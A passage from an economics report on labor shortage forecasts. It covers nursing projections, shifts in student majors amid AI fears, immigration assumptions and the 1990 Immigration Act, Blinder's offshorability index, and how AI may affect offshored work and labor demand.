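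The forecast may have helped prevent the shortage it predicted. In *Will the RN Workforce Weather the Retirement of the Baby Boomers?*, Auerbach, Buerhaus and Staiger (2015) think that warnings of a shortage probably contributed to the doubling of nursing school enrollment. But the move toward entering nursing later in life began in the late 1990s, before they published the first forecast, and it accounts for about half of the change in their projections. The warnings can therefore explain at most the other half, to which pay, the economy and the campaigns also contributed.

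Auerbach, Buerhaus and Staiger (2007) reported in *Better Late Than Never* that nursing schools had turned away more than 147,000 qualified applicants in a single year for lack of teachers, classrooms and hospital placements. The researchers therefore thought expanding the schools would be more useful than persuading more students to apply.

### Nursing now

Auerbach, Buerhaus and colleagues (2024), in *Projecting the Future Registered Nurse Workforce After the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that the number of registered nurses dipped in 2020 and 2021 but grew to 3.37 million by 2023, and they expect 4.56 million in 2035. When they reran their model with data only up to 2012, it again underestimated the number of nurses in 2022, because more people entered nursing and more nurses worked through their sixties than it projected.

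Official projections still show a shortage of nurses. HRSA's *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025) projects a shortage of 8 percent in 2028, or 267,330 nurses, and 3 percent in 2038. An earlier HRSA projection, reported by the Texas broadcaster KVIA, was 10 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2037. HRSA assumes that graduation, departures and participation will follow past patterns, much as Buerhaus and colleagues did in 2000.

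HRSA also counts nurse practitioners, anesthetists and midwives separately, whereas Auerbach and colleagues include them. With them included, HRSA's figures for 2035 show a supply of about 4.1 million and a need of about 4.0 million, so there is no shortage. If Auerbach and colleagues are right about supply, the country would have about half a million more nurses than HRSA expects it to need.

Neither total reflects local shortages, such as those at rural hospitals that cannot find staff. HRSA expects nonmetropolitan areas to be 11 percent short of nurses in 2038, compared with 2 percent in metropolitan areas. It projects a 22 percent shortage in California and 79 percent more nurses than needed in Wyoming.

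Many current nurses may also leave. Becker's Hospital Review's *National RN shortage to shrink, LPN demand to swell* cites a 2024 survey in which 22 percent planned to retire within five years and 18 percent to leave for other reasons. If everyone who planned to retire did so, about 176,000 nurses would retire each year, more than twice the number Auerbach and colleagues had projected for the 2020s, so some of these plans will probably change. Meanwhile, new groups continue to enter nursing, including men looking for a stable career, according to Hsu's (2026) NPR report *With nursing in high demand, more men look to the field*.

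### What students have chosen since ChatGPT

Nursing is also one of the fields students now choose as a refuge from AI. Computer science is the main field they are leaving. The table gives recent figures from individual colleges and programs.

| Program | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science undergraduates, University of Tennessee | 2024 to 2025 | −17% |
| Computer science bachelor's degrees, Stanford | 2025 to 2026 | −14% |
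| Computer science majors, Carleton College | Seniors to juniors, 2026 | 73 to 34 |
| Registered apprentices aged 24 and under, US | 2022 to 2024 | +20% |
| Enrollment, Teach for America | 2022 to 2025 | +43% |
| Applications, Teachers of Tomorrow | 2025 to 2026 | +30% |

The Tennessee and Carleton figures come from MarketWatch (2026), the Stanford figure from *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* (Bensen, 2026), and the rest from *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026). Journalists chose these examples to illustrate a trend, so they are a poor guide to its size, but Yoder also cites national data from the National Student Clearinghouse showing computer science falling and health professions rising.

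Students are mostly changing fields rather than giving up on college. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrollment rose 0.6 percent in fall 2026, with growth only at community colleges. Master's enrollment fell sharply, and The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists uncertainty about AI in technology fields as one cause, along with cost and new limits on federal loans.

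Part of this looks like an ordinary cobweb. Tennessee had 291 computer science undergraduates in 2015 and 672 in 2024, so its number of graduates was growing just as firms cut back on hiring beginners. But overproduction alone would not explain the American payroll data, because extra graduates should lower pay and raise the number of young people working as developers, and that number fell.

A simple response to pay also doesn't explain the fall in enrollment. Average pay in computer systems design has grown much faster than in other industries since 2022, so a student looking only at average salaries would have had little reason to leave.

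Graduates' difficulty finding a first job, or predictions about AI, could also explain the change. Job placement matters to many students. Marcus (2026), in *As some colleges strain for students, others with hot majors are bursting*, reports that applications to Maine Maritime Academy have risen 27 percent since 2022. Over 90 percent of its graduates find work within three months, and their median pay after four years is $113,298, against $60,377 for graduates in general.

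Predictions about AI also seem to affect career choices. Yoder interviewed a University of Wisconsin student who gave up marketing for teaching after seeing ChatGPT do his summer internship tasks. The head of Teachers of Tomorrow told Yoder that many new participants had feared AI would eliminate their previous jobs. In a Pew Research Center poll, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years. Students seeking the highest pay would not choose teaching, so these people are probably choosing work they expect to last. The enrollment data cannot separate that motive from the lack of entry-level jobs, which affected the same students at the same time.

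Researchers do not yet know whether people who change occupations because of AI benefit from doing so. Yoder found that researchers had little information even on how many people were retraining because of AI, and most of those who retrained have not been in their new occupations for long.

### The radiologist prediction

Radiology is an earlier case in which a prediction about AI could have discouraged people from entering an occupation. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said that people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

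Surveys in the following years found that worries about AI put some medical students off radiology. This did not reduce the supply of radiologists, because American hospitals limit the number of training places and other applicants filled nearly all of them. Hospitals offered more places in 2025 than in 2016 and were still competing for radiologists. Hinton later said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

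If hospitals had taken his advice, the supply of new radiologists in the United States would have stopped around 2021, because doctors train for about five years after medical school to enter the field. Radiologists work for about 30 years, so the country would have lost roughly a sixth of them by 2026.

Nursing schools, like radiology programs, had more applicants than places. With such a surplus, a frightening forecast can discourage some applicants without reducing the number of graduates. Computer science departments that expanded during the boom have less protection, so when fewer students apply, fewer graduate.

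### Training too few or too many

A student who starts a four-year degree now has to guess what AI will do by 2030. The cobweb example can show how a wrong guess affects engineers' pay. It again starts with 100,000 engineers earning $80,000. If forecasters warn that AI will cut demand by 18,000 and students believe them, the number of engineers falls to 92,000, which is the right number if the forecast is correct. The table shows pay four years later.

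| | Demand holds up | Demand falls by 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Students ignore the warning | $80,000 | $62,000 |
| Students believe the warning | $88,000 | $70,000 |

When students believe a false warning, employers are short of 8,000 engineers at the old salary and have to pay 10 percent more, and their customers bear much of that cost. When students ignore a true warning, the engineers bear the cost. Because employers rarely cut salaries, many engineers would lose their jobs instead of taking lower pay. If pay stayed at $80,000, 18,000 engineers would be out of work rather than 10,000.

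A student who trains for a field that collapses loses years of study and tuition, while one who avoids a field that turns out well can still do well elsewhere. It is therefore reasonable for each student to be cautious, but if most of them avoid the same field, they can cause a shortage in it.

Nursing shows how long such a shortage can last. In 1995 the Pew Health Professions Commission predicted a surplus of nurses. A shortage began three years later. It left 126,000 hospital nursing jobs unfilled in 2001 and became the longest in fifty years. Young women had been turning to other careers since the 1980s, so the commission did not cause the shortage, but its forecast gave schools no reason to prepare. The smaller generations of nurses stayed smaller as they aged, until people who became nurses later in life made up some of the difference.

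A hiring cut has a similar effect. If an occupation with 30-year careers takes on 20 percent fewer beginners for five years, its total workforce ends up only about 3 percent smaller. But ten years after the cut began, one in five of the workers who should have five to ten years' experience is missing, and employers cannot train replacements quickly. If AI can do their work by then, employers will not need the missing workers. If AI progress or adoption falls short, employers will have to bid against each other for the remaining ones, as they did for the engineers in year 0 of the cobweb.

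Shorter training reduces the harm from both mistakes. The accelerated nursing degrees that brought in many late entrants take 12 to 18 months, so students can wait longer before committing, and schools can respond to an actual shortage instead of a predicted one.

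## Migration and offshoring

Employers who cannot find enough workers at home can hire migrants or move the work abroad. Governments decide how many migrants may come, but firms can usually offshore work without permission, so they can use offshoring to ease a shortage even when they cannot use migration.

### The immigration number in a projection

Labor supply projections require an assumption about future immigration. According to Horrigan, BLS used Census Bureau estimates for its 2002 to 2012 projections of 1.1 million legal immigrants a year from 2000 to 2005, 900,000 a year from 2006 to 2010, and 1.3 million a year in 2011 and 2012. These estimates total 10.4 million for 2003 to 2012, and the Department of Homeland Security counted about 10.5 million new permanent residents in that period.

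The match was partly luck, because the Census Bureau's figure was too low for 2006 to 2010, when about 1.1 million people a year became permanent residents, and too high for 2011 and 2012. The count of new permanent residents also leaves out people who entered illegally and people who left. Immigration does not explain why the Bureau of Labor Statistics overestimated the 2012 labor force, since its population projection was nearly right.

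Immigration caused much larger errors in the projections for 2000. Fullerton found that those made in 1986 and 1988 underestimated the population aged 16 and over by about 5 million. He attributed the error to net immigration after ruling out births and deaths. Nearly everyone who would be 16 or older in 2000 had already been born, and most of the people who lived longer than expected were too old to work. The immigrants had arrived either during the projection period or before it, in which case the starting estimate had missed them. Consistent with this, Hispanic people made up 11 percent of the population aged 16 and over in 2000 but accounted for 38 percent of the 1986 projection's error.

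BLS projected a labor force of 141.1 million for 2000. This was almost exactly right because BLS underestimated the population and overestimated participation, and the two errors canceled out. At the actual participation rates, the population projected in 1988 would have supplied about 137 million workers, 4 million fewer than the real labor force. Immigrants the projection missed therefore added almost 3 percent to the labor force, somewhat more than people retiring later added between 2002 and 2012.

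Over longer periods, immigration affects a population projection more than almost any other assumption. The Population Reference Bureau (2009) reported three Census Bureau scenarios that differed only in immigration and put the US population in 2050 at 399 million, 423 million and 458 million. The Census Bureau's main projection at the time was 439 million. By December 2012 it had cut that to 399 million, matching the lowest scenario, partly because immigration had fallen after 2008, according to *Growth Slows, But No End in Sight in Latest Census Projections* by NPG, which campaigns for a smaller population. The Population Reference Bureau points out that the Census Bureau acknowledges that migration, unlike births and deaths, depends heavily on public policy.

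### The NSF paper and the Immigration Act of 1990

Shortage forecasts can also change immigration policy. Congress passed the Immigration Act of 1990 while NSF's projected shortfall of 675,000 degrees was circulating. The act raised the number of permanent visas for workers and their families from 54,000 to 140,000 a year and created the H-1B visa for temporary workers in jobs that usually require a degree. The House hearing that discredited the shortfall took place more than a year later.

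NSF's published projection left out pay, but someone in the same division had analyzed it in detail in an undated internal paper, *The Pipeline for Scientific and Technical Personnel*. The paper estimates that a 1 percent rise in real starting salaries increased the number of new science and engineering PhDs by about 3 percent three years later. Among US citizens alone, the increase was only 1 percent.

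The author then asked what would happen if the number of foreign citizens earning PhDs levelled off at 5,000 a year. To meet the expected need after 2000, the share of American science graduates who went on to a PhD would have to rise by two-thirds. At an assumed elasticity of 2, this would require real pay to rise by one-third. Academic researchers' pay would rise from $64,000 in 1987 (in 1984 dollars) to $75,000 by 1996 and nearly $100,000 soon after 2000.

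The result depends on the elasticity. With the citizens' own elasticity of 1, pay would have to rise by two-thirds, to about $125,000. The author also acknowledged assuming that employers would want the same number of PhDs at any salary. If a 1 percent rise in pay led employers to want 0.5 percent fewer PhDs, the required increase would fall from 33 to about 27 percent.

The author wrote that more foreign PhDs would "hold down the level of PhD salaries" and suggested giving permanent residence to foreign students who completed a doctorate in the United States. The author also argued that larger subsidies for doctoral students would be "much more cost effective to the nation" than letting salaries rise, partly because students would receive the subsidies immediately but higher salaries only years later.

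Eric Weinstein found the paper among documents that NSF had given to the House investigators, and traced it to Myles Boylan, the NSF economist who had pointed out that new graduates were a small part of the supply of scientists. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How & Why Government, Universities, & Industry Create Domestic Labor Shortages*, Weinstein claims that the alarm was meant to help NSF, universities and industry avoid paying scientists the full American market price. In his account, NSF first studied both supply and demand in private, then published studies of supply alone, which gave Congress a public justification for the 1990 act.

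The paper supports part of this claim. Someone at NSF understood that higher pay could close the gap, calculated the increase needed, and preferred cheaper remedies. The note on House's December 1988 memo, which rejected higher salaries, also supports this.

Weinstein dates the document to 1986, just before the public shortfall studies, but its author used a survey of students who entered college in the fall of 1987. At least this version was therefore written after the public study of April 1987. The author also called for "serious attention" to the possibility that PhDs earned too little to attract the best Americans. Engineers with new doctorates earned only 10 to 15 percent more than engineers of the same age with bachelor's degrees. The author recommended recruiting more women and minorities as well.

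The 1990 act also had aims beyond increasing the supply of scientists. Most of the permanent visas it provided were for relatives of people already in the country, and it set aside others for countries that had sent few immigrants. NSF's warnings of a shortage probably made it easier to argue for the employment visas. Weinstein's article does not show that Congress intended to hold down scientists' pay, although a larger supply of scientists would tend to do so.

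### The surge and the restriction

Immigrants have supplied much of the recent growth in the American labor force. Since 2007 the labor force has grown about 0.55 percent a year, but its US-born part has grown only about 0.3 percent, according to the Economic Policy Institute. The economist Dean Baker notes that immigrants accounted for 6.6 million of the 19.2 million jobs the economy added between 2014 and 2024.

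Forecasters did not foresee how much immigration would rise after the pandemic. CBO estimated that net immigration (arrivals minus departures) reached 3.3 million in 2023, compared with an average of about 900,000 a year in the 2010s. In February 2024 it raised its projection of the labor force in 2033 by 5.2 million people, mostly because of immigration. That revision was larger than the gap of 3 million between new jobs and new workers that SHRM warned about in October 2021.

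The Trump administration has restricted immigration since 2025, and forecasters have had to revise their figures again. In September 2025, CBO projected that the government would remove 290,000 immigrants between 2026 and 2029, and it moved the year when deaths would begin to exceed births from 2033 to 2031, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026, CBO moved that year to 2030, after which immigration would account for all population growth. The country would have 2.4 million fewer people of working age than CBO had projected a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). CBO uses the projections in *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) for its budget and economic forecasts.

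Even forecasts for the current year have differed widely. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)* projected that the population would grow by 0.47 percent in 2026, or about 1.6 million people. Seven months later, *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026), by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute, estimated that the population would probably shrink. It concluded that net migration was negative in 2025 and would probably be negative in 2026 as well.

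Gooding (2026), in *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans*, reports that between 70,000 and 260,000 more people left the United States than arrived in 2025, and gives a range of 340,000 to 890,000 for 2026. The main cause in 2025 was a fall in arrivals, from about 4.7 million to 2.6 million, not removals.

Annual net migration has fallen from about 3.3 million in 2023 to about −0.6 million in 2026, a drop of 3.9 million. If 60 percent of migrants work or look for work, the labor force gains roughly 2.3 million fewer workers a year. That is 1.4 percent of the labor force, more than twice its average yearly growth since 2007. With the elasticities used earlier (0.3 for supply and 0.5 for demand), one year of this reduction would raise pay by up to 1.75 percent. The real effect is probably smaller because migrants are also customers, so lower migration also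 reduces the demand for workers.

The change also makes it harder to see AI's effect on employment. BLS projects 5.2 million new jobs between 2024 and 2034, according to Baker, or about 43,000 a month. The economy added 160,000 a month in the previous decade. Anyone who compared the two figures without allowing for population could mistake a shortage of new workers for a collapse in demand for labor. The share of people in work is a better guide here too, because a smaller population does not automatically lower it.

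Policy could also change again. Gooding reports that after heavy Republican losses in the November 2026 midterm elections, President Trump said his deportation policy may have been "too tough" and suggested a possible deal with Democrats. A labor force projection for 2030 depends partly on whether they reach a deal.

### Hiring workers abroad

Firms that cannot bring in foreign workers can hire them abroad. This was one of Freeman's main reasons for doubting that a shortage was coming. In the 1990s, China, India and the former Soviet bloc joined the world economy, a change Freeman called "the great doubling". He estimated that the global economy had 2.93 billion workers in 2000, and would have had 1.46 billion without those countries.

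Freeman's figures imply that the new countries doubled the number of workers but added only about 22 percent to the capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. He estimated that capital per worker fell to 61 percent of what it would otherwise have been. It would have fallen to about half if they had brought no capital.

Freeman thought the working-age population of the United States was the wrong measure of the labor available to American firms. The United Nations projected that between 2000 and 2025 the number of people aged 15 to 59 would grow by 20 million in the United States and by almost 1.2 billion worldwide. Poorer countries were also educating more people, and the US share of the world's college students had fallen from about 30 percent in 1970 to 14 percent in 2000. Freeman therefore expected competition from abroad to put pressure on American pay, including that of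 highly skilled workers.

This was also a forecast, but of a surplus of workers rather than a shortage. Unemployment was low in 2019 and 2022, which shows that competition from abroad did not leave the United States with a lasting surplus of job seekers. It may still have held down pay, which unemployment figures do not measure.

Nobody knows exactly how much work firms have moved abroad. Horrigan wrote in 2004 that no systematic data existed, and he described how offshoring distorts other statistics. If a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year, then replaces 20 of them by buying their work from a company in India, the same sales are divided among 80 employees, and sales per employee rise from $100,000 to $125,000. The remaining staff look more productive although they work as before. Replacing the 20 employees with software would raise sales per employee in the same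 way, so rising output per worker cannot show by itself whether software or workers abroad replaced them.

### Blinder's count of offshorable jobs

In the mid-2000s, many Americans feared that the internet would let firms send office jobs abroad as they had sent factory jobs. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the Princeton economist Alan Blinder tried to count the jobs at risk, using O*NET, a government-sponsored database of the tasks and working conditions of more than 900 occupations.

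Blinder and his research assistant asked up to three questions about each occupation. If the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States, as nurses, farmers and child care workers do, the occupation scored 25 or less on a scale of 100. If the worker could be anywhere, it scored 76 to 100. Computer programmers and data entry keyers scored 100. If the worker had to be near colleagues or equipment, the score depended on whether the whole workplace could move abroad. Most factory jobs could move, and scored 51 to 75. Jobs whose workplace had to stay, such as oil field work, scored 26 to 50.

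The number of jobs at risk then depended on where he drew the line:

| Definition | Lowest score counted | Occupations | Jobs in 2004 (millions) | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 51 | 210 | 28.9 | 22.2% |
| Moderate | 37 | 240 | 33.4 | 25.6% |
| Aggressive | 26 | 284 | 37.8 | 29.0% |

Blinder thought the share of US jobs that might become offshorable within a decade or two was probably between 26 and 29 percent. An offshorable job was one whose holder could face competition from workers in countries such as India or China. He cautioned that firms would move only some of these jobs.

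Other researchers reached very different estimates. Ashok Bardhan and Cynthia Kroll counted only occupations in which offshoring had begun or was planned, and estimated that 11 percent of jobs were vulnerable. Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer used the geographical concentration of occupations within the United States to judge which services could be traded over a distance, and arrived at 38 percent. Kletzer, using a related measure, rated lawyers and judges as highly tradable and data entry keyers as almost impossible to offshore. Blinder took this as a reason to rely on human judgment.

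Blinder's offshorability scores were hard to reproduce. He built a mechanical score from five O*NET measures of personal contact, and its rank correlation with his own scores was only 0.16 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). He also paid a human resources professional to score the occupations independently. The two agreed on whether a job was offshorable at all in 587 of 799 occupations, or 73 percent. Blinder reported a kappa coefficient of 0.79 for agreement beyond chance, but the counts he printed give 0.44. Among occupations that both considered offshorable, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.38.

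Blinder found almost no relationship between a job's offshorability score and its pay or education level. But workers in the most offshorable occupations, about 5.7 million people, earned roughly 14 percent less than expected for their education. Few service jobs had moved abroad by then, so the threat of competition may already have been holding down these workers' pay, though other features of their jobs could also explain the difference.

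### What happened to those jobs

Twelve years later, Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the freelancing platform Upwork, compared the scores of 414 occupations with Census Bureau data on their job growth over the previous decade (*Overboard on Offshore Fears*, 2019). Occupations that Blinder had rated easy to offshore had grown about as fast as the others, whether or not Ozimek weighted the occupations by size.

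*The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a New York Times report on Ozimek's findings. Ozimek had data for 26 of the occupations Blinder rated highly offshorable. Over ten years, 15 of them gained jobs and 11 lost jobs, and the 26 together lost fewer than 200,000. Blinder's next group gained more than 1.5 million. Among the highly offshorable occupations, data entry declined as expected, but the number of actuaries continued to grow.

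The share of people working from home grew fastest in the occupations Blinder had scored as most offshorable. Across all occupations, it rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017. Technology had made it possible to do these jobs outside the office, but firms mostly hired people elsewhere in the United States. Even on Upwork, where clients can hire from anywhere, American clients hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country. Ozimek credits shared language and culture, along with the skills of American workers. His employer earns money from remote work and benefits from this conclusion, but the employment figures come from public data.

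Ozimek's test can miss offshoring when demand for an occupation is growing. Suppose employers want 20 percent more of some kind of work and move a tenth of the original jobs abroad. An occupation with 100,000 American workers then grows to 110,000. If other occupations also grew by 10 percent, the test would find no effect, even though 10,000 jobs had moved abroad. Demand for programming and data analysis grew quickly in these years, so the test probably missed some offshoring. Some of the effect of foreign competition may also have fallen on pay, which Ozimek did not test.

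His result is nevertheless strong evidence against the idea that offshorable jobs are about to disappear. In 2007 Blinder noticed that his offshorability scores were unrelated to the job growth BLS projected for each occupation, and suggested that BLS might be too optimistic about the offshorable ones. The evidence to 2019 suggests that BLS was right not to expect slower growth in those occupations, even though it relied largely on past trends and its analysts' judgment.

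Researchers build AI exposure scores much as Blinder built his index. They read a description of an occupation's tasks and judge what a technology could do. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used a similar procedure for their 2013 estimate of jobs at risk from computers. Many of the same occupations also score highest. Computer programmers, for example, are at or near the top of both Blinder's index and the AI exposure index that Sanzenbacher used.

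Fears about AI could prove right even though fears about offshoring did not. When American firms hired more programmers in India, Indian pay rose, which reduced the savings from moving more jobs there. Blinder mentions reports of shortages and pay increases there in 2007. Suppose an American programmer costs $40 an hour and an Indian one $10, and their pay grows by 3 and 10 percent a year. After ten years the American costs about twice as much instead of four times as much. AI has no comparable limit. Heavy demand can make computing power scarce for a while, but the cost of a given task has tended to fall as the systems improve. Offshored work also still needed a person to do it, so the total number of jobs in the world did not have to fall.

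### AI and the work already abroad

AI may affect jobs in India and the Philippines before it affects similar jobs in the United States. A company that hires an overseas contractor to run its call center has already written down the procedures, measured the results and learned to manage the work from a distance. It can replace the contractor with AI by letting the contract expire, without dismissing its own staff.

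Automating offshore work saves less, though. If an AI system can do an hour of customer support for $5, replacing an American who costs $25 saves $20, while replacing someone in Manila who costs $8 saves only $3. A firm looking for the largest savings would automate the American job first. Which effect is stronger depends on how much it costs to redesign the work, and that cost is probably lower for tasks that firms have already defined for a contractor.

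The evidence so far is ambiguous. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest information technology services company, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 percent of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason. The denial is weak evidence either way, because a company that sells AI services has little reason to alarm its staff but also little reason to hide savings from its investors.

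The evidence is better on how AI changes the work itself. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced in stages an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents who had the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. The assistant also improved agents' English, particularly outside the United States.

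These findings have opposite implications for jobs abroad. If each agent solves 15 percent more customer problems and the number of problems stays the same, firms need 13 percent fewer agents. But better English removes one reason for keeping this work at home, so firms may send more of it abroad. The AI assistant was in use before ChatGPT was released and only helped human agents. Newer systems can handle many conversations alone, which strengthens the case for expecting job losses.

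### Whether the work comes home

AI could also bring some work back to the United States, because the difference in pay matters less when fewer people do the work. Suppose a support center needs 100 agents, who each cost $25 an hour in the United States and $8 in the Philippines. Suppose also that running the center in the Philippines adds $500 an hour in management, training and lost customers.

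| | Without AI | AI handles 80% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Agents needed | 100 | 20 |
| Pay saved by hiring abroad, per hour | $1,700 | $340 |
| Extra cost of distance, per hour | $500 | $500 |
| Cheaper location | Philippines | United States |

In this example, the Philippines loses 100 jobs and the United States gains 20. American employment statistics would show a small increase, and a politician could truthfully say that jobs had returned to the country.

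The result depends on the cost of distance staying fixed. If that cost shrank with the number of agents, the remaining 20 jobs would stay in the Philippines. If AI also translated conversations and checked quality, the cost of distance would fall for other work, including jobs that firms had never considered moving. Blinder scored college teaching as impossible to offshore because he assumed that technology would improve steadily, without breakthroughs such as a hologram of a professor in Bangalore delivering an economics lecture. His index therefore shows which jobs could move with the technology he foresaw, and the list would probably be longer now.

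American payroll data on young workers cannot show how much offshoring is happening. A firm that stopped hiring junior programmers in Texas and hired them in Hyderabad would look the same in this data as one that replaced them with AI. Data on employment in the same firms' foreign offices would distinguish the two explanations. If employment there was rising while hiring at home fell, offshoring would be part of the cause.

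### Migrants when jobs disappear

Migration can also shrink a surplus of workers, if fewer people come or more leave when jobs are scarce. NPG notes that migration fell between 2008 and 2012, when unemployment was high. Some visa rules encourage this response. For example, an H-1B worker who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave the country.

Changes in migration would help most if AI displaced the kinds of workers who migrate. Horrigan's figures on the occupations of recent immigrants in 2000 to 2002 are old, but they show how uneven that match can be.

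| Share of workers in each group | People who did not immigrate | Immigrants who arrived 1 to 5 years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| Management | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Computer and mathematical | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Construction trades | 5.2% | 10.7% |
| Food preparation and serving | 7.5% | 20.4% |

Recent immigrants were more than twice as likely as other workers to have computer jobs, which are highly exposed to AI, but only about half as likely to have office support jobs. If AI mainly displaced office support workers, most of those affected would have no other country to return to. If fewer cooks and builders immigrated, that would not help the displaced workers much unless they were willing to do that work.

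The total effect would also be limited. Net migration averaged about 900,000 people a year in the 2010s. If 60 percent of them worked, a complete halt at that rate would remove 2.7 million workers over five years, or about 1.6 percent of the labor force. That is roughly a sixth of the reduction needed to match a 10 percent fall in demand for workers. The actual offset would be smaller because the migrants' spending would disappear too.

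In 2026, net migration is already below zero. The government was restricting migration while AI was spreading, so the decline is not evidence that migrants are responding to AI. If demand for workers fell sharply now, migration could reduce the surplus of workers only if even more people left.

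## Demand and productivity

Retirement, training and migration change the number of workers an economy has, while the number employers want depends on how much customers buy, how much each worker produces and what labor costs. Some American shortage forecasts started from a GDP target and fixed both output and output per worker in advance, so a slower-growing labor force could only appear as a shortage.

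### When labor becomes expensive

Scarce labor gives firms a reason to use more machines and reorganize work. Suppose a warehouse pays its packers $40,000 a year, and a machine that does the work of two packers costs $90,000 a year. The machine costs $10,000 more than the two packers it would replace. If packers become scarce and their pay rises above $45,000, the machine becomes cheaper and the warehouse needs fewer packers.

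Changes like this have a large effect over long periods. By Cappelli's comparison, the economy grew eightfold after the late 1940s while the workforce only doubled, which implies that output per worker grew by roughly 2.5 percent a year. That is well above the 1.7 percent in Freeman's reconstruction of the shortage forecasts, and fast enough to close the whole gap for 2030.

Cappelli also wrote in *Understanding and Managing People* that productivity had grown fastest when labor markets were tight, because wages were rising then. If so, a real shortage would partly correct itself. But productivity growth could also cause wage growth, since firms with fast-growing productivity can afford to pay more. Comparisons between countries suggest that labor scarcity encourages automation. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's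 finding that the countries with the most old people relative to workers also have the most robots per worker.

Where no machine can do the work, higher wages raise prices, and customers buy less. Suppose wages make up 70 percent of the price of home care. If caregivers' pay rises 10 percent, the price rises 7 percent. If families buy 0.5 percent less care for each 1 percent increase in price, they buy 3.5 percent less, and agencies need 3.5 percent fewer caregivers. The shortage shrinks, but some families have to provide the care themselves or go without.

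Retirement also reduces spending. *Fears of Economy-Wide Labor Shortages Are Completely Groundless*, which the Washington think tank ITIF published in 2012, called a general shortage impossible because a society cannot for long consume more than it produces. Suppose 100 workers each produce and spend $50,000 a year. Ten of them retire on pensions of $25,000, which the other 90 pay for through taxes. Output and spending both fall from $5 million to $4.5 million, so employers need only the 90 workers they have, but the average person is 10 percent poorer.

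The result changes if the ten retirees live on their savings instead. The 90 workers can then spend everything they earn, and total spending is $4.75 million, about 5.6 percent more than the economy produces. Imports, higher prices or higher interest rates must close the gap. ITIF was answering the commentator Conor Sen, who had said that the United States would have too few workers in less than a decade. The tight labor market of 2021 came within that period, although the pandemic explains much of its timing.

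### How much the recession explains

The recession that began in December 2007 probably explains less than half of the error in the forecast of a labor shortage for 2010. Herman's subtraction gave a shortage of 10 million workers. The actual figures gave at least 8 million more people than jobs, so the forecast was off by at least 18 million.

Unemployment averaged 4.6 percent in 2007 and 9.6 percent in 2010. In a labor force of 154 million, those rates equal 7.1 million and 14.8 million unemployed people, so the recession accounts for about 7.7 million of the swing, or just over 40 percent. Replacing the 2007 rate with the 4.0 percent that BLS had assumed for 2010 raises the estimate to 8.6 million, still less than half. People who lost their jobs and stopped looking for work do not affect the estimate, because they reduced the number of jobs and the labor force equally.

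Without the recession, there would have been about as many jobs as people in the labor force, instead of the forecast shortage of 10 million workers, and around 7 million people would still have been unemployed. This estimate is rough because the counts of jobs and people come from different surveys and some people have two jobs. But it suggests that the recession caused the large surplus of workers in 2010, and that the forecast shortage would not have occurred even without the recession.

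Forecasters could not have known when a recession would come, but they could have allowed for one. Cappelli noted that slower labor force growth limits the economy only at full employment, which the economy almost never reaches.

Employers' fear of a labor shortage can also limit job losses in a downturn. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, reports that many firms at first avoided cutting jobs in recent years of economic weakness, partly because they expected skilled workers to become scarcer. Unemployment rose only moderately.

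### Slow labor force growth in Europe

Slow growth in the labor force need not make workers scarce. Freeman pointed out that Europe's labor supply grew slowly in the 1980s and 1990s without creating a shortage or reducing high youth unemployment. In the United States, young people's pay fell relative to that of older workers when the baby boomers started work in the 1970s, but it did not rise when smaller generations followed in the 1990s. Freeman thought that the state of the economy, the way a country sets wages, and technology affected young workers more than the size of their generation did.

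The size of a generation has some effect on its unemployment rate. *Cohort Crowding and Youth Labor Markets* (Korenman and Neumark, 1997) compared 15 countries over more than 20 years and found that larger young generations had higher unemployment, with an elasticity of up to 0.5 or 0.6. At an elasticity of 0.6, if a generation is 20 percent smaller, its unemployment rate might fall from 20 percent to about 17.6 percent. But between 1970 and 1994, youth unemployment in 11 European countries rose by 16 percentage points on average.

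Korenman and Neumark expected shrinking generations to help young people in Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, but only a little compared with changes as large as the rise in Spain's youth unemployment rate, which passed 50 percent in 2012, after the financial crisis.

### The same mistake about AI

A forecast of AI job loss makes the opposite error if it assumes that output stays fixed while the labor needed to produce it falls. *人口減少時代の未来設計図* (Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, 第一生命経済研究所, 2026) assumes that software could eventually replace 25 percent of the average Japanese worker's labor, and robots and other machines another 15 percent. It then treats AI as able to reduce the demand for labor by the full 40 percent. This would be right if people bought no more when goods and services became cheaper.

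How much more customers buy when the price falls depends on the elasticity of demand, defined here as the percentage increase in sales when the price falls by one percent. Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers each handle 100 clients' accounts a year and charge $500 for each. AI then lets each bookkeeper handle 125. If labor is the only cost and competition makes bookkeepers pass the whole saving on to clients, the price falls to $400.

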